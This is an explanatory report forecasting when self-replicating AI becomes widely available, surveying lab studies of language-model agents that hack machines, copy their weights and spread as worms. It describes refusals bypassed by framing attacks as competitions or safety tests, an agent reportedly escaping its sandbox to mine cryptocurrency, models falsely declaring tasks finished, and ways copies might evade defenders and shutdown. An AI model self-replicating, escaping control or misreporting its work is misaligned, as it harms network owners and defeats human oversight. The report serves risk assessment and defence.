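# When self-replicating AI will be widely available: forecasts, open-weight release and security at frontier labs

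## What self-replicating AI is and what wide availability means

Self-replicating AI is an AI system that can place a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. It resembles a computer worm, a malicious program that spreads across a network by copying itself from machine to machine. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Such worms carry a fixed set of attacks that their makers chose in advance, so defenders can stop them by repairing the few flaws the attacks rely on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a worm that contains a language model can examine each machine it meets, work out an attack to fit, and try another if the first fails.

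Researchers have already built self-replicating AI systems in laboratories. How soon many people will have good ones depends on when the most capable models can spread under harder conditions, and on how long others then take to get equally good models. Estimating either requires some care with terms, because "self-replication" covers several different things.

### Weights, harnesses and agents

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus some ordinary software to run it. Training produces the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model or change it by training it further. Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and sell access. People who use these closed models send text to a company's computers and get text back, without receiving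 the weights.

On its own, a model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and the two together make an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The harness (called a scaffolding program in the paper) sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the types of action it can take. The model writes what to do next. The harness extracts the command from that text, runs it on a computer, adds the command and its result to the prompt, and sends the updated prompt back to the model for the next step.

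The harness also makes copying possible. A model cannot normally read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, but the weights are a file, and an agent with a command line on the machine that stores them can copy it. The paper itself studies a different kind of self-replication, in which tiny models write out the code and training material from which a successor learns to do the same. That kind is closer to biology, since errors can occur and evolution can act on them. The dates in this report are for the first kind, in which the copy is exact.

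### What a system has to do

To self-replicate, an AI system must reach another computer, put its weights and harness there, and start the copy running. The copy must then be able to do the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) formally describes the first three steps as an agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself without human supervision, by reproducing its weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software a program needs) on other machines.

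*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks the job into finer steps. The paper comes from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The agent has to find a web application on the target machine, exploit a flaw in it to extract a username and password, log in, and confirm that it has full control. Then it has to locate its own weights, transfer them, start the software that runs the model, and get an answer from the new copy. Palisade counted a run as a success once the copy answered, and measured separately whether the copy could go on to attack a further machine. The second standard is much more important, because a copy that can reproduce leaves an unknown number of machines to clean up instead of two.

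Definitions differ on how long a copy has to last. *SOCK* (2025), a proposed benchmark for self-replication, includes persistence across different computing environments in its definition. It criticizes earlier tests for leaving this out, along with practical matters such as paying for computing power. That criticism of the tests is fair, but a system can copy itself and still lose every copy within a week, so it is clearer to treat copying and persistence separately.

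The usual name for the larger package is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. The term comes from Kinniment and colleagues' report, written at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. By Kinniment and colleagues' definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- earn an income, whether by honest freelancing or by crime online;
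- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into extra computing power;
- install its weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt a different one.

Only the third item is replication. A worm that runs on stolen machines also doesn't need the first, because it doesn't have to pay for them.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left stealing the weights from a developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful after the weights had leaked, when the system might already have access to them and malicious people could be training the model further to bring out its abilities. This is the right choice for a question about wide availability, because nobody needs to steal the weights of a model that its developer has published.

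### What the system copies

In most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent sent the weights directly from its own machine to the target. The copy has its own model and harness, so it keeps working if the original disappears.

In a smaller number of runs, the agent downloaded the same weights again from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, though nobody had suggested this. The result is much the same, but the method only works if the model's weights are public and the site is reachable. Air and colleagues saw it most often with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic. Claude had no access to its own weights, so the test had it install those of Qwen, an open-weight model. A closed model that does this well has shown the skills for replication but has not copied itself.

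An agent can also spread without moving any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose individual character is stored in about 50 kilobytes of text files while its model runs on a company's servers. According to the essay, such an agent need only rent a server with its owner's login, copy the text files to it and start a new instance. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, a megabyte of text takes about a second to upload, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, about a terabyte, would take more than nine days.

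An agent that uses a company's model instead of running its own copy depends on other businesses. The company can refuse to serve it, the hosting firm can close its server, and a bank can stop its payments. These controls are imperfect because the agent can switch model providers, and according to the essay, shutdown would probably become very hard if the agent could fall back on an open-weight model. Still, someone can cut the agent off while a company supplies its model, so the most important cases for this subject are agents that don't rely on such a company.

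A self-replicating AI can also copy the model to some machines and only the agent to others. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, infected machines with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs these models, host a full copy of an open-weight model. Weaker devices host only the agent, which sends its queries to an infected machine that has the model. The worm doesn't rely on a company to run the model, so there is no account to suspend.

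### Ability, inclination and who starts it

Air and colleagues distinguish a system's capability to replicate if it tried from its propensity to try, and they measure only capability, as METR did in 2023. When a model in METR's tests refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would make a plan, and let it continue.

News reports on self-replicating AI don't always make clear what is being copied. SecurityWeek described an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents with conflicting tasks deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The experiment is evidence about how the agents behave under competition, but the malware replicated, not the model.

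An outbreak could begin with a person releasing a replicating agent on purpose, for money, espionage or mischief, or with an agent copying itself on its own initiative. In the second case, the agent needs the inclination as well as the skill. If it runs on a closed model, it must also copy its weights out of the developer's systems or find a substitute for them. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, though other researchers have provoked models into trying. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts commenting on the Palisade study were more worried about criminals than about runaway AI.

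A model's propensity to replicate on its own hardly affects the date of wide availability, because a person who wants a replicating agent can tell it to replicate. Refusals are a weak barrier if that person has the weights, since further training can remove the refusals. Palisade often got around the Qwen models' refusals just by describing the attack as a hacking competition or a safety test. If thousands of people have a capable model, only one of them has to start it replicating.

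### Three stages

Whether an AI can replicate itself depends on the obstacles it faces. The three stages below are this reference's own working division, not a standard in the field.

In stage one, an AI copies itself to a weakly protected computer prepared for the test. The Palisade experiments are the model for this stage. Each target had one easy flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and a usable login where the agent could find it, and the prompt told the agent which machine to attack. An October 2026 experiment by Anthropic also belongs to this stage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that a worm had to spread among eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the machines asked for no login at all and that Anthropic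 had "engineered" the experiment "to succeed". His objection is a fairly accurate description of stage one. Success at this stage still matters, because moving and starting a model of many gigabytes is hard, but it is little evidence that an AI could copy itself across well-defended networks.

Stage two is spreading through a varied network that has common flaws and no active defenders. This stage is modeled on the test by Guan and colleagues, which used 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, each with flaws of a kind found in real corporate networks. The worm had to find each machine's flaws on its own, and over seven days it copied itself to about 20 of them on average.

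Stage three is lasting growth across real networks while defenders try to remove the copies. The average copy must set up more than one new copy before somebody finds it and shuts it down. This is far beyond stage two. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 33-machine network was vulnerable by design and that the worm's makers did nothing to make it stealthy. It adds that dividing a network into segments, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching would still cut off the spread. A stage-three system would keep growing despite all of these measures. It would also have to find suitable machines on the open internet, which Air and colleagues did not test and think is probably the main bottleneck. Nobody can responsibly run a stage-three trial on real networks, so evidence will stay indirect until such a system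 escapes or somebody releases one.

### Wide availability

A capability is widely available when ordinary criminals and hobbyists can obtain and use it. These are people with no special access, no large budget, and skills that many others share. A capability held only by one laboratory or one state is not widely available, even if the state stole the weights. Such cases are also dangerous, but the holders are few enough that others can identify, watch and perhaps deter them, which does not work once the weights are on a hundred thousand hard drives.

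Self-replicating AI is in reach when people have the weights, a harness, hardware and enough skill to put them together. For stage one, all of these were available by May 2026. Every model that completed Palisade's test from start to finish with its own weights was open-weight and ran in a harness anyone could download. The smaller ones needed a single GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues published their prompts and set-up code. Stage two is less clear-cut. The worm ran on an open-weight model, but Guan and colleagues withheld the harness, which accounted for much of the small model's effectiveness. They plan to share it only with vetted researchers, so anyone else has to build their own.

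A lack of skill may also slow attackers for a while. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that attackers can now download GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and run it on their own machines. But it also quotes a researcher who thinks criminals still lack the skill to use AI at scale as much as they want to.

After a frontier model (one of the most capable models in existence at the time) reaches a given stage, that stage becomes widely available as soon as one of three things happens: a developer publishes the weights of such a model, someone leaks the weights or steals and distributes them, or other developers independently build an equally capable model and it reaches the public. Suppose a closed model reaches stage three in January. If its developer would publish the weights after three years, a leak would come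 after two years, and a rival's open-weight model would catch up after ten months, then stage three would become widely available in November.

Because the shortest of the three delays sets the date, lengthening only one of them may not push the date back. Perfect security at one company achieves nothing if a competitor publishes first, and a ban on publication achieves little if the weights leak. When forecasters are uncertain about all three delays, the expected value of the shortest is never longer than the expected value of any one of them, and it is usually shorter, because any of the three could turn out to be short.

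The date matters because nobody can recall a published model. Anyone can download it and no company controls where it runs, so developers have no "centralized off switch", as Nolan puts it. Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that better harnesses and further training can later make the same model a more dangerous agent, so a model that falls short of a stage at release may reach it after copies have spread around the world.

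That leaves defenders with the period when only a closed model has the ability. During that time, its developer can monitor how people use it and cut them off, and everyone else can fix vulnerabilities and rehearse a response. A delay of some months may not help much. The WannaCry worm exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months, but many organisations had not installed it.

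## Tests of whether models can copy themselves

In 2023 no language model was close to copying itself onto another computer, so researchers tested the separate skills it would need. By 2025 they could test the whole process, first on machines the model had permission to use and then, in 2026, on machines it had to break into. The whole-process tests are much better evidence, because a model that is good at every step can still fail to do the steps in order or to recover when one goes wrong.

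### Separate skills

In METR's 2023 tests, Kinniment and colleagues gave 12 tasks to four agents, three running on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to stealing a student's university login with a fake email. In one task, a small-scale version of replication, the agent received an Amazon cloud account and had to rent a server, install an open model called GPT-J and get text out of it. Kinniment and colleagues designed all 12 tasks to be easier than autonomous replication and adaptation in the real world, so a system capable of that should have passed nearly all of them.

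The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made reasonable plans and carried out many of the steps, but didn't recover from mistakes. In the fake-email task, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions with almost no human help. Early on it researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the student volunteer, and then wrote a personal email based on that research. Kinniment and colleagues concluded these agents were far from being able to replicate in the wild. They also warned that the result gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

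A year later the scores were still very low. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports 100 trials on replication tasks, such as loading an open model onto a rented cloud machine so that other programs could query it. GPT-4o succeeded in none of them, though it usually completed some of the steps, such as logging in to the machine. A few runs passed the automatic grader, but people who checked them found that the model had started a web server with the right interface and no language model behind it. Replication tests therefore have to check that the copy works.

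The most thorough breakdown of the skills is RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, worked backwards from an agent living independently on the internet and asked what it would need. They arrived at four domains:

- obtaining the model's weights, for example by getting them off a server with some protection;
- obtaining resources, which means money or computing power;
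- replicating onto new computers;
- persisting there, by keeping access and avoiding a return to human control.

The four domains contain 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. In one family, an agent has to deploy a copy of itself across a network, and the copy must be able to do the same. In another, the agent has to use a fake selfie and a matching ID card to pass a know-your-customer check, the identity check that financial firms run on new clients.

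Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original tests, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on their hardest versions. A model got credit for a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts would get credit about half the time. This scoring suits a test for danger, since an agent outside the test can also try again, but it doesn't show that the model was reliable.

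The models did well where the interface was clear. They could rent servers of the right size, handle cryptocurrency, write programs that spread themselves, and take weights from lightly protected systems. They failed the identity check completely, often because they drew a crude ID card with basic graphics code. They also struggled to take weights from more realistically protected systems and to set up copies that would last. Some failures may not reflect a lack of ability. AISI's *RepliBench* post describes models that declared a task finished without doing anything, and others that noticed the environment was simulated and then refused to continue.

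AISI reasons from these results that a model unable to do all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that can do them all might still fail to replicate. The first inference depends on how the agent replicates. A worm that runs an open-weight model on stolen machines could fail most of the tasks in two of the four domains, obtaining weights and obtaining resources, and still spread. A model's ability to pass the identity check, which was one of the main obstacles in 2025, is therefore of little use as a warning sign for AI worms.

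AISI has also tracked progress on 11 of the 20 families. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The often-repeated rise "from 5% to 60%" comes from these results.

The rise is real, but the 60% figure is an average across skills. The top models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at replicating onto new machines and persisting there, which are the skills that matter most here. The average is also a poor guide to whether a model can complete a series of steps. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of five steps, and no retries, would complete all five about 8% of the time.

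The tasks are also simpler than self-replication in the real world. AISI simulates outside services such as payment processors and email verification where it can, while a real agent would have to complete every step in sequence without anybody noticing. AISI has seen the abilities improve "only in controlled, simplified environments", and at the end of 2025 it thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Since RepliBench tests the parts separately, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model had reached any of the three stages.

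AI developers now have less reason to publish figures like these. Air and colleagues trace how the two leading companies downgraded self-replication in their safety policies. Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024 it reduced this to a "checkpoint" that didn't require them, and in 2026 it dropped replication from those thresholds altogether. OpenAI moved replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Oddly, these changes came while the measured ability was climbing. Much of the detailed evidence from 2026 comes from outside groups. Anthropic's October study of household devices is an exception. GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data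 Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

### Copying to a machine the model may use

In early 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They built 32 agents from 32 open-weight models and gave each one ten tries. They left out closed models because a copied agent would still depend on the company's server.

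A short instruction told the agent to replicate itself as a new running instance and gave it a passkey for requesting a second computer (actually a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate machine). Without further guidance, the agent had to find its own files, move the weights and the harness, install the supporting software, and start both the model and the agent program. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the agent's list of requirements, so it had to notice what was missing. At the end a tester greeted the copy, and the trial counted only if the copy responded. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes.

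Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, Qwen2.5-32B from Alibaba and Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 from the French company Mistral, succeeded in seven tries out of ten. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and one of these, Qwen2.5-14B, succeeded in three tries out of ten. A model of that size can run on a mid-range personal computer. More capable models tended to succeed more often. The correlation between a model's success rate and its average score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was 0.69, and no model with an average below 39 succeeded. Pan and colleagues think models may have been able to copy themselves since June 2024, judging by when the successful ones came out.

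In some trials, the second computer was deliberately set up with missing tools, a restricted network or too little disk space. Some of these runs still succeeded. This is useful evidence because an agent that can only copy itself onto a perfectly prepared machine would be easy to stop.

Pan and colleagues said their results contradicted those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both companies had tested their own models, including o1, o3-mini and Gemini 1.0, on tasks related to replication and reported that the models could do only a few of them. Yet the models in the Fudan study generally ranked below o1 and Gemini 1.0 on public leaderboards. Pan and colleagues think the companies failed to draw out what their models could do. They point to the harness, which neither company had described in enough detail for anyone to check. The Fudan harness made the model state what was still missing, record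 what it had learned and plan three steps ahead before each action.

The harness probably explains part of the difference in scores, but the tasks also differed. The companies asked a model to set up another model, usually Mistral-7B, on a new machine. A Fudan agent had to reproduce an installation that already worked on its own machine, and the folder it copied included a script for starting the model. Copying a working installation is easier than building one from parts, so a low score on the companies' tests and 70% on Fudan's could both be correct. The Fudan task is closer to what a replicating agent would do, since such an agent always has a working installation to copy. On the narrow question of whether models could copy themselves when given access, Pan and colleagues were right and the companies' results were too reassuring.

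In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the quality of evidence for eight worrying properties of AI systems. They rated autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies they weighed, the Fudan study and RepliBench, pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability. It also seems to overstate the conflict, since the Fudan test measured copying alone, while RepliBench also covered money, identity checks, protected weights and long-term survival. A model can be good at copying itself and still be bad at the other tasks. The review came out in October 2026 but covers systems only up to the middle of 2025, so it leaves out the two strongest studies.

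The Fudan result is at the easy end of stage one because the agent copied itself to a computer prepared for the test and didn't have to break in.

### Breaking in as well as copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added a break-in to the test. They ran more than 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the prompt. The versions varied in the stated purpose (such as a hacking competition, a benchmark or a safety evaluation) and in how much information they gave the agent about what to copy.

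The table gives the results for the first target. The number before the B in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The dates for the closed models show how quickly the results changed.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
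| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
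| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These rates leave out refusals, and some would be much lower if refusals counted as failures. GPT-5.4's would fall from 33% to 15%, and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%. It's right to leave refusals out for open-weight models, since users can train the models not to refuse. The 15% figure is more realistic for someone who can only use GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's service.

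The closed models were all copying Qwen's weights, so the 81% is not evidence that Opus 4.6 could copy itself. Palisade sensibly uses the closed models' scores as a preview of what open-weight models will do once they are as capable.

Palisade notes that the open model Qwen3.6-27B already matches the closed model GPT-5.4 at a 33% success rate, but this doesn't show that the two are equally good at the task. With so few runs, either model's true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The tasks also differed. GPT-5.4 had to move about 119 gigabytes of weights belonging to a much larger model, and do everything in one session. Qwen3.6-27B moved its own smaller file, and it handed the copying to a second agent that started with an empty memory. The result does show that a model small enough for one GPU can do the whole job.

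Palisade recorded which of eight milestones each run reached. These results are more informative than the final scores because they show where the runs failed. The next table gives the share of runs that reached each milestone, again excluding refusals.

| Milestone | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the website | 100% | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
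| Got a username and password | 100% | 100% | 97% | 72% | 58% |
| Logged in | 100% | 100% | 97% | 66% | 58% |
| Confirmed full control | 100% | 100% | 97% | 64% | 58% |
| Found the weights | 97% | 100% | 97% | 26% | 56% |
| Transferred the weights | 22% | 86% | 97% | 19% | 56% |
| Started the model | 11% | 70% | 94% | 19% | 33% |
| Got an answer from the copy | 6% | 16% | 81% | 19% | 33% |

Claude models' success rate at copying themselves rose from 6% to 81% in nine months because they got better at installing a large piece of software on an unfamiliar machine, not because they got better at hacking. They were already as good at breaking into this target as the test could measure. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 moved them most of the time but rarely got an answer from the copy. The increase is therefore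 limited evidence about harder targets, where the early models might have failed at the break-in and improvement might have been slower.

The Qwen models' failures are more spread out. Qwen3.5-122B failed most often at the handover to the second agent: it took full control in 30 runs, but the weights were found in only 12. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfers that timed out or to the model running out of context, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. *SOCK* had also identified retaining context as a major obstacle in 2025. These problems are relatively easy to fix, and a better harness or a faster connection would help. Palisade hadn't tuned its harness for any particular open model or trained any model for the task, so the open-weight scores are better read as a lower bound on what these models can do.

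#### Copies that make copies

In one of its two tests of chains of copies, Palisade saved the state of a machine that an agent had taken over and set up, then used that machine to attack a new target with a different flaw. With Qwen3.5-122B, the second step produced a working copy in 9% of runs and the third step in 6%, excluding refusals.

The better-known demonstration used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and didn't intervene again. The agent broke into the second machine, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. Each of the three targets had a different kind of flaw, and the prompt contained no attack code. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. When the researchers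 stopped it, the last copy was working and could have continued.

This one successful chain proves that the process can repeat, but it is little evidence of how often it would. If each step independently worked a third of the time, three in a row would work about once in 27 attempts. A real worm might succeed more often, because it could retry after a failure and attack many machines from each copy, so one failed step wouldn't stop it from spreading. But the researchers had arranged for the name in the prompt to lead to the next target at every step, so no copy had to search for a victim.

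Security specialists were mostly unimpressed by the targets. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a less frightening result in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that the agent had performed "a sequence of fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". Both are right that the targets were easy. Air and colleagues say that real websites rarely leave a machine's login where an intruder can read it, and that an attacker would usually need further steps to get from the website to the underlying machine. But neither objection applies to the new part of the experiment, in which a model that had broken in copied its own weights to another machine and got them running, and the copy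 could then repeat the process.

Even the four-machine chain stays at stage one, because the agents never had to choose where to go.

### A worm on a network of 33 machines

A month later, Guan and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, tested whether a model could make such choices. They released their worm from one machine inside a sealed network built to resemble a company's and left it alone for seven days. The worm ran on an ordinary open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU and that they hadn't trained further. They repeated the experiment 15 times.

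On average the worm identified the flaw on 31.3 of the 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a working copy of its agent on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. Guan and colleagues report that it took control of 73.8%, which seems to be a share of the 31.3 machines whose flaw it identified, since 23.1 is 70% of 33. The worm reached seven generations of copies in two runs, the most in any run, and about five on average.

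Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the worm had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable method but then wrote faulty code. It did well overall because when one copy gave up on a machine, another could try a different approach. A low success rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to how far a worm will get. Language models have been getting better at writing correct code quickly, so the same worm with a newer model would probably do better.

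The worm also attacked three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. It looked up published information about the flaws while it was running and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A model with fixed weights can therefore exploit flaws that were made public after its training, as long as somebody publishes the details and the worm can read them.

The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. Growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the easy machines ran out. An outbreak in which every copy keeps making more copies should speed up early on. 33 machines may be too few to show this, but these runs don't demonstrate exponential growth.

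#### Did the worm copy its model?

In the main experiments, the worm spread its agent program to 61.8% of the network but did not copy the model. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several imitation networks at once, so every copy of the worm sent its queries to a shared pool of GPUs. When the worm captured one of the five machines that were supposed to have a GPU, it started more agents there but didn't install a new copy of the model.

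Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could install and run the model itself, using real GPUs. It did so and launched a new agent on the same machine in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). They argue that the shared pool didn't inflate how far the worm spread, because a copy that fails to install the model can use one already running elsewhere, but they accept that the pool may have made the spread look faster. However, each run ended after seven days, so a slower worm might also have reached fewer machines. A full run in which the worm depended entirely on models it had installed itself would provide stronger evidence.

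This is still a stage-two result, and it shows the spread through the network separately from the installation of the model on a captured machine. Combining them seems to require more GPUs and some engineering, but it doesn't obviously require a smarter model.

#### How much of it was the harness?

The worm's developers did much of the work in advance by building a harness that divides an attack into eight phases and gives the model only the tools and information it needs for the current one. Within each phase, the model answers narrow questions about what the plan should be, whether the plan repeats a failed one, what to do next and what the result means. A memory system records discoveries, and a library supplies advice about particular kinds of flaw. If an attack isn't making progress, the harness makes the model try something else, because the model otherwise tends to persist with bad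 ideas.

The harness also includes ready-made tools for copying, which Guan and colleagues added because the model kept making mistakes when it installed the worm's software by itself. With the tools, it started a working copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. The Toronto worm is therefore weaker evidence than Palisade's study about what a model can work out alone, because Palisade used general-purpose harnesses and its agents chose how to transfer and start the weights.

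The need for a harness hardly counts against the result when estimating the date of wide availability, because somebody has to build it only once and every later copy includes it. Guan and colleagues conclude that the design of the harness, more than the ability of the model, had been limiting such systems. If so, the Toronto worm is an example of a published model reaching a new stage after its release. The model came out in 2025, when most evaluators thought models of its size were too weak to matter, and by June 2026 it was running a stage-two worm without any change to its weights. A forecast based only on when better models will arrive could easily be a year late.

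### Planted flaws, missing defenders and human prompts

Critics of these experiments usually object that the researchers planted the flaws, nobody was defending the machines, and a human told the model what to do. All three objections are true, and they seriously weaken some of the conclusions but don't affect others.

The planted flaws were ordinary. Guan and colleagues took theirs from public lists of weaknesses that attackers really use, and many real break-ins rely on known flaws, bad settings and weak passwords. A model that finds and exploits such a flaw on a test machine has shown a skill that would work elsewhere. But every machine on the Toronto network had at least one flaw and could reach every other machine. If only one machine in twenty were vulnerable, the worm would spend most of its time on targets it couldn't enter, and it might run out of reachable machines. The 61.8% is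 a share of machines that were all vulnerable, so it can't be used to predict how much of a real company a worm would infect.

The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because it means none of these tests directly measures stage three, where copies have to multiply faster than people remove them. Subtracting some percentage from the results wouldn't account for defence, since a single administrator could end an outbreak on the first day or miss it for weeks. The Toronto worm also did not hide its activity, so it left plenty of traces. A test with real defenders would have to include a worm that tries to evade them, and it isn't clear which side would win.

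The prompts matter much less for claims about what models can do than for claims about what they are inclined to do. In the four-machine chain, the agent passed the prompt along with the weights, so one instruction was enough for every later copy. The prompts made the job somewhat easier. Palisade's prompt identified the target and instructed the open-weight agents to hand the copying to a second agent. The Fudan prompt contained little beyond "replicate yourself" and where to get a computer, so it tested planning better, though on a much easier task.

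Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. Neither Palisade nor the Toronto group trained a model specifically for replication, which a determined attacker with the weights could do. Palisade also didn't tune its harnesses. Both studies have aged, too. Opus 4.6, the best performer, dates from February 2026, and in Palisade's data the Claude models improved from 16% to 81% in a single generation.

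More realistic tests would settle some of this. Somebody should build a sealed test network with patched machines, monitoring software and a team of defenders. But Uuk and colleagues argue that for the most dangerous abilities, researchers may be unable to collect highly realistic evidence responsibly. They warn against treating this limit on the evidence as a sign that models lack those abilities.

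## What copies need to keep running and spreading

An AI worm that spreads well on a test network could still die out within days on the internet. Guan and colleagues tested their Toronto worm under easy conditions. The researchers supplied the GPUs, every machine had a flaw, and nobody removed any copies. Stage three, where defenders fight back, is much harder. The worm needs its own computing power, a way for its copies to share information, and new methods when old ones stop working. Its copies must also survive long enough to replace themselves.

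### Computing power, stolen or rented

An AI worm needs a machine that can run a model, or a connection to one, while an ordinary worm needs very little from the machine it infects. The cheapest way to get this computing power is to steal it. As Guan and colleagues stress, each new infection costs the attacker nothing once the worm runs on stolen machines, so the outbreak doesn't end when its maker runs out of money or goes to prison.

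The supply of suitable machines still limits how fast the worm can grow. Each target in the Toronto test took hundreds of calls to the model, and only machines with a GPU could run the model. A worm that has captured one GPU and a thousand cameras can attack from a thousand places, but only one machine can run the model to plan the attacks. The number of running copies of the model therefore matters more than the number of infected devices, and may be far smaller. There are many GPUs the worm could capture, since the two types used in the Toronto experiments belong to classes that have shipped in the millions over the past four years.

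An agent could also rent computers, which takes money and an account. Cloud providers commonly ask new customers for a payment card and a phone number, and may demand identity documents if an account looks suspicious. These checks are a real obstacle for an agent starting from nothing, since the models in AISI's 2025 tests failed the identity check completely. A provider that spots a fraudulent account can also shut down everything on it at once.

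Identity checks do much less to stop an agent that takes over somebody else's account. The keys that programs use to log in to cloud services often sit in files on employees' computers, and a worm that controls such a computer can copy them. Guan and colleagues deliberately kept their worm from using stolen keys, to show that it didn't need them, but they expect that a later worm could use them. The provider would already have checked the account owner's identity, so spending limits and alerts for sudden GPU use would help more than repeating the check.

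According to Live Science, researchers linked to Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and used computing power without permission to mine cryptocurrency.

### Communication between copies

Copies can work alone, but they would waste effort attacking the same machines. In the Toronto experiments, each agent reserved a target through a coordination service before attacking it. The agents also pooled the passwords they found, so one agent could log in to a machine with a password that another had just taken from a different machine. New agents started with a list of the remaining targets. If a machine running the model became overloaded or went offline, the agents sent their queries to another.

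Guan and colleagues argue that this design has no single point of failure, since surviving copies keep running and can reinfect cleaned machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026) also argue that a replicator would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to shut off, in Anthropic's October study of household devices, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

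The authorities have broken up decentralised networks before, though an AI worm would leave them no server to seize. GameOver Zeus was a botnet, a network of infected computers under criminal control, with at least half a million Windows machines that passed messages to one another. In 2014 the FBI and its partners fed those machines false lists of their neighbours, until they were communicating only with computers that the authorities ran. An AI worm that shares passwords and target lists might have the same weakness, because defenders who capture one copy could read the information it holds and try to mislead the others. The worm's maker could reduce this risk by having copies authenticate their messages or share less, though sharing less would slow the worm down.

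### Adapting when a method fails

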